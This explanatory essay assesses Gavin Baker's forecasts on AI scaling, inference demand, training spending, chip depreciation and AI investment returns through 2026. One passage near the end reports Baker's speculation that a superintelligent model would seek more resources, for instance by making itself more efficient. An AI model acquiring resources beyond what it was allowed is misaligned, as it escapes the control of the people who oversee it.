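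The gains may not fully compound. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems with many attempts. Training had mostly taught the models to find quickly what they could already find by trying repeatedly, so the gains from training and from extra attempts partly overlapped. These models were small by the standards of leading labs, and longer training on more varied tasks may do more.

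### Toby Ord's objection

The philosopher Toby Ord thought that many people had misread the new charts. A straight line on a logarithmic compute axis means that costs rise exponentially while performance rises steadily. Ord called this the signature of brute force in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025). In the *Large Language Monkeys* experiment, researchers ran ordinary models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted the best answer, which produced curves much like o1's. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force, but the chart was not evidence of this.

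The o3 results had the same weakness. On Ord's reading, the cheaper o3 run used more than ten times the compute of the cheapest o1 run, and the expensive one more than 1,000 times, so nobody had compared the two models at equal cost. Ord expected the cost of a given result to fall about fourfold a year. At that rate a thousandfold reduction takes five years, so OpenAI's rise from 32% to 88% showed what might be affordable in 2030 rather than three months of progress.

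Costs may fall faster than this. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* puts the decline at about tenfold a year, which would shorten the wait to three years, still much longer than "three months".

A better reply is that a lab doesn't have to sell the expensive answers. In a comment on that essay, the writer Gwern argued that much of the point of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successor. The lab pays for a long search, removes the dead ends from the reasoning that worked, and trains the next model to reach the answer directly. The search becomes a training cost, which the lab spreads over every later user. Gwern was guessing at OpenAI's strategy, and agreed with Ord that search raises a score at once but "asymptotes hard", after which further gains require a smarter model.

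Ord also said that real progress would mean a steeper curve or a higher plateau. Some evidence of a higher plateau soon appeared. ARC Prize found that systems using a single chain of thought clustered around a ceiling of 30% on the original puzzles, well below the released o3's 53%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, o3 scored under 3% in April 2025, and doubling its spending per puzzle from $1.22 to $2.52 raised its score by only one point. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 85%, according to the newsletter Signal to Noise. Deep Think also has a large compute budget, but it seems very unlikely that o3 could have reached that score by spending more.

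### What a score means without a budget

By 2026 the problem Ord had found in one chart affected model testing in general. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, usually compares them at a fixed level of spending. It notes that this works less well when scores keep rising at high spending than when they level off early. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that scores do keep rising on its cybersecurity tasks. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. A test with a limit below 10 million tokens would have recorded all of these as failures.

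Token counts also don't show whether reasoning models carried AI progress. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high with a sixth of the output tokens once the testers let it keep its earlier reasoning and compact its history.

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown proposed that labs plot performance against compute instead of reporting single scores. He also proposed updating safety frameworks to account for users who spend heavily. Doing this thoroughly would be expensive, because a careful evaluation can take dozens of queries on each of hundreds of problems. At $1 million of inference per query, 30 queries on each of 300 problems would cost $9 billion.

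Brown had posted that benchmark charts now need time, tokens or compute on the horizontal axis. Baker called the post "just so profound" on the BG2 podcast of 11 June 2026, according to The Transcript Desk's *The SpaceX IPO, Fable 5, AI Capex Update & Market Check*. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards. Baker said nobody knew how capable Mythos was because nobody had run it continuously for a year, and the next model would arrive before anybody could. Adding Brown's axis would also change Baker's ARC-AGI slide, since GPT-4o spent about 20 seconds on each puzzle, while the best-scoring version of o3 took nearly 14 minutes and cost $4,560 per puzzle.

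## What did Baker predict about demand for compute, and what happened?

Baker made two forecasts based on his views on scaling. Spending on training would keep rising because no lab could risk stopping first, and inference would need far more chips because models now reasoned at length before answering. Demand for compute in the first half of 2026 was about as strong as Baker had predicted. Some of his figures look much too high, and by December it was still unclear whether the people paying for the chips would get their money back.

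### Why labs would keep spending on training

Baker described training as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by making the selfish choice, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. In an invented example, two labs each gain 10 if both spend modestly. If only one spends heavily, it gains 15 and the other loses 10. If both spend heavily, each gains 2. Each lab gains more by spending heavily, whether its rival spends modestly (15 instead of 10) or heavily (2 instead of −10), so both spend heavily and each gains 2 instead of 10.

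The dilemma depends on that −10. If a lab can catch up cheaply by copying published methods or training on a rival model's answers, it loses little by waiting, and the dilemma disappears.

Microsoft did hold back for a while. In February 2025, 許 of the Taiwanese financial site Anue reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had spoken of a possible glut of data centres and of renting instead of building. In the May 2026 interview published by The Transcript Desk, Baker said that Microsoft had "flinched" and lost allocations that were difficult to win back. That supports Baker's argument only while chips are scarce, because an allocation is worth little once they are plentiful.

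On All-In in December 2024, Baker said a lab could realistically spend $100 billion to train one model within two or three years. That window has only just opened, but the figure looks far too high if it means the cost of a single run. Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, used roughly as much compute as 120,000 H100s supply in four months. Even at $4.08 per chip-hour, the price of renting a newer Blackwell in April 2026, that compute would cost about $1.4 billion. Spending $100 billion in four months at that price would take 8.5 million Blackwells. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's total AI computing power at about 20 million H100s, which those Blackwells would roughly match if each does the work of 2.5 H100s.

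The forecast of $100 billion is more plausible as the price of a data centre. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said an AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, so $100 billion would buy a little under two gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that OpenAI's entire capacity was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. But a lab can use a data centre to train many models and serve customers, so the data centre's price isn't the cost of training one model.

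### DeepSeek and the demand for inference

Reasoning models generate many more tokens per answer, and whether this increases spending depends on how fast the price per token falls. To use invented figures again, if a reasoning model uses 20 times the tokens at a tenth of the price, spending per question doubles. If it uses 5 times the tokens at that price, spending halves.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and open reasoning model. DeepSeek said its training cost was under $6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips.

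Baker thought the cost figure was misleading. According to 許's summary of his post on X that month, he accepted that DeepSeek had made real algorithmic advances but noted that the $6 million left out earlier research and ablation experiments, which remove or change one part of a model at a time to see what it contributes. In a later account published by The Transcript Desk, Baker said it was "super clear" by the day of the sell-off that R1 was the most positive thing ever to happen to compute demand. He said that GPU prices in Amazon's Asian data centres had already doubled, and that American rental prices began rising two or three days later.

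This is the right kind of evidence, though Baker was recalling it 16 months later, without published price data. His view at the time was more mixed. In the January post, he wrote that cheaper training should raise the returns on AI, but that R1 was not good for training budgets in the near term. He called models running on people's own devices the biggest risk to the companies profiting from AI infrastructure.

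Later events supported the optimistic half of Baker's prediction. Amazon Web Services handled more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in all its previous history, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026).

### Would 95% of compute go to inference?

In late February 2025, a week after Grok 3 came out, Baker posted a more specific forecast. As 許 reports it, pretraining would need only two or three giant data centres, and 95% of compute would go to inference, spread over perhaps six to ten smaller sites near users. Baker also warned that frontier models without access to unique data, such as that from YouTube, X or Instagram, might earn no return. If so, few companies would have a reason to pretrain.

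Baker later softened that view, saying that xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had opened up a lead. Anthropic's success fits poorly with his original view, because the company owns no social network or video site. Its advantage may come from a different kind of private data. In the June 2026 BG2 episode published by The Transcript Desk, Baker's colleague Andrew Fox said that Anthropic and the coding company Cursor held more proprietary coding data than existed on the public internet.

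Baker's prediction of a small share for pretraining can be consistent with his argument soon afterward that pretraining still had far to go, if total compute grows fast enough. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 1.9 two years later, by Epoch AI's figures. If pretraining's share had dropped from 50% to 5% over that period, it would still have used about 0.1 gigawatts, on more efficient chips. For pretraining's power use to grow despite such a drop, total capacity would have to rise more than tenfold.

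The 95% forecast is harder to reconcile with the $100 billion one from two months earlier. If two or three labs each spent $100 billion on pretraining and this was 5% of the total, the industry would be spending $4 trillion to $6 trillion on compute. Baker may have expected labs to train on a giant cluster and then use it to serve customers, in which case the same chips would count toward both training and serving customers.

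Current estimates of the inference share are well below 95%. Activant Capital puts it at roughly two thirds of AI compute, up from one third in 2023, and reports that the cloud company CoreWeave uses more than half of its fleet for inference. On BG2, the investor Clark Tang suggested that about 35% of spending went to developing the next model, and Fox thought that figure was falling. These estimates roughly agree, though all three sources are in the business of investing in AI. The inference share can be much lower within a single lab. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and about $2 billion on inference.

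Baker was right about the direction, but two thirds is far below his figure of 95%. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to separate from inference, because a model in training spends much of its time generating attempts at problems, and chips do the same work when a model answers a customer. Counting that work as inference would bring the share closer to Baker's figure.

### Did the spending pay off?

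David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, doubted that AI revenue could justify the chips. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), Cahn started from Nvidia's expected sales of about $150 billion a year. He doubled this because GPUs are only about half the cost of running a data centre, then doubled it again because the companies renting the chips need a margin of their own:

$150 billion × 2 × 2 = $600 billion

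That is how much customers would eventually have to spend on AI to pay back one year's chips. Nvidia's data-centre sales reached $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, and the same calculation for a year of sales at that rate gives about $820 billion. Spread over a six-year working life for the chips, this would be about $137 billion a year, but each further year of chip purchases would add to the revenue needed.

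Baker answered by looking at the accounts of the companies buying the most GPUs. Most of them are public, so anyone can calculate their return on invested capital (ROIC), which is after-tax operating profit divided by the capital put into the business. By Baker's calculation, their ROIC was higher than before they increased their spending on AI.

This is good evidence that the early spending didn't ruin big technology companies, but weaker evidence that chatbots and reasoning models paid off. Baker acknowledged that part of the gain came from moving advertising and recommendation systems onto GPUs. That is a real return on chips, but Meta could have earned it without a frontier language model. The companies also cut staff in 2022 and 2023, which raised profits regardless of how they used GPUs.

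Depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads a chip's cost over its working life, also lags spending. A hypothetical company with $200 billion of capital and $50 billion of annual profit earns a return of 25%. It then buys $60 billion of chips, which add $20 billion a year to profit before depreciation. If the chips last six years, depreciation is $10 billion a year and the return falls to 23%. If they last three, depreciation is $20 billion a year and the return falls to 19%. While purchases are rising quickly, the accounts mostly show depreciation on the smaller purchases of earlier years, so returns look better than they will later.

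According to The Transcript Desk, Baker predicted in May 2026 that chips would last much longer than this, for 10 or 15 years, because data centres can now split each answer between two kinds of hardware. An old GPU processes the question, and a faster chip, such as one from Cerebras (an Atreides investment), generates the answer. MBI Deep Dives says the same GPU model may depreciate at different rates for different owners, depending on how hard they run it, how scarce power is and whether they have less demanding work to move it to. Google can find such work for an old chip more easily than a small company that only rents out GPUs.

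Cahn and Baker could both be right, because they measured different companies. A cloud company earns a good return when it rents chips to an AI lab, even if the lab pays the rent with investors' money and loses money on every customer. The loss appears in the lab's accounts, not in the public companies' ROIC.

Some of that money goes in a circle, such as when Nvidia invests in a customer that then buys its chips. In a16z's *Gavin Baker and David George on Positional Strategy in AI*, Baker conceded that this was "objectively happening, although at small scale". He thought Nvidia did it to compete with Google's TPUs, and that customers didn't need the financing to buy the chips. Whatever the motive, if a lab depends on its supplier's money, its chip orders are weaker evidence of what users will pay for.

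### What Baker thought could go wrong

On Invest Like the Best in December 2025, Baker described a period of perhaps three quarters when companies would be paying for huge numbers of Blackwell chips but using them only to train models. Training brings in no revenue until somebody pays to use the trained model. In the invented example above, with a six-year life, the return would fall from 25% to 15% while the new chips earned nothing.

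Revenue did arrive soon afterwards. Activant Capital reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent monthly revenue times twelve) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But Anthropic mostly used chips from Google and Amazon, so its growth is weak evidence of the return on Blackwell. The strain was clearer in the big companies' cash flow. On BG2, host Brad Gerstner said free cash flow at the seven largest American technology companies had dropped about 80% from a few years earlier.

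That December, Baker's biggest worry was that AI on a phone would be good enough. If a trimmed-down model answered most questions for free, many people would stop paying for better answers from a data centre. By May 2026 he seems to have been less worried. The Transcript Desk's transcript attributes the relevant line, "I'm probably less worried about an edge AI bear case than I was", to the host, but it fits Baker's argument that people would use as much compute as they could get.

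In the same interview, Baker called a violation of the "bitter lesson" the biggest risk to all of AI. The phrase comes from an essay by computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human ingenuity. A violation would be a discovery that lets models improve with much less compute. Baker said the people closest to AI doubted this would happen. He was less sure, because he thought a superintelligent model would seek more resources and might get them most quickly by making itself more efficient.

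This seems to conflict with his reading of DeepSeek, in which a more efficient model was good for demand. Demand rises only if use grows faster than efficiency. If a discovery cuts the compute per task tenfold and people run 20 times as many tasks, demand doubles. If they run only 5 times as many, it halves. Economists call the first outcome Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. R1 was cheap per token but used many tokens, so it raised both efficiency and use. If all models suddenly became more efficient, use could take a few years to catch up, which would be long enough to hurt anyone who had borrowed to buy chips.

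Baker also worried about a bubble in AI. He said investors should expect one because railways, canals and the internet had all had one. He hoped the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC would prevent it by expanding slowly, and said TSMC's capacity decisions were the one thing he would watch. He also wished there were more sceptics, because he had found nobody like himself who wasn't very bullish on memory chips.

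### Demand in 2026

Rental prices are the best public test of demand, because they show what people will pay for a chip now. In late 2025 most observers expected prices to fall steeply, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By spring 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, and some were subletting parts of their clusters. On 13 April, Tunguz (2026) reported in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* that a Blackwell chip cost $4.08 an hour to rent, up 48% in 60 days.

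Rental prices then stopped rising, at least on the spot market, where customers rent without a long contract. Big cloud companies were still reporting shortages in their results that summer, but spot prices for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, had held flat, according to *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* (Tunguz, 2026). Memory prices were climbing, so the cost of new chips was rising faster than the rent on existing ones. Flat prices after such a large jump still point to strong demand, but no longer to a worsening shortage.

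Capital spending rose, as Baker expected. Alphabet spent about $91 billion in 2025 and said in February 2026 that it planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year. On BG2, Gerstner cited a Morgan Stanley forecast of $1.1 trillion of capital spending in 2027, though he thought $1.5 trillion was more likely. He compared this with perhaps $300 billion of revenue for all the AI labs. Gerstner thought the revenue figure was low, according to The Transcript Desk, and Baker agreed with him that the spending made financial sense.

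Companies can recover this spending only if revenue keeps growing very fast. Spread over six years, $1.5 trillion of equipment costs $250 billion a year, before electricity, staff or the chips bought in other years. Some of the equipment will bring in revenue from ordinary cloud customers and advertising. Tang's point that about a third of the spending wasn't yet meant to earn revenue is less reassuring, because a lab that stops training new models soon loses customers to one that keeps training them.

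Baker was bolder about revenue. In May 2026 he said that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach "well over $200 billion" in annualised revenue that year, partly because they were moving heavy users from flat subscriptions to paying by use. Fortune reported that OpenAI's figure was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, December 2026). Counting sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, would add about $20 billion. Even then, Anthropic would have to supply most of the total, reaching more than $130 billion by the end of the year, from around $50 billion in May. That isn't absurd given how quickly Anthropic was growing.

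### Returns to investors

Demand for compute can keep rising while the people who fund it lose money. In making a case for open-source models on BG2, Baker argued that if free models catch up with those of the leading labs, the labs will earn less on each token and more of the customer's money will go to chips. That would be good for Nvidia and bad for anyone who bought shares in a lab at its peak valuation. OpenAI had both rising demand and losses in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026).

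Shares in AI companies fell sharply that autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, and the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction. These declines do not prove that demand for compute fell. Nvidia's shares had also dropped after DeepSeek, and investors who sold then missed a later rise.

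Debt makes this fall harder to dismiss. In May, Baker was reassured that companies were still paying for the build-out overwhelmingly from operating cash flow, and said crashes are particularly severe when debt has funded the boom. By late November, the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026).
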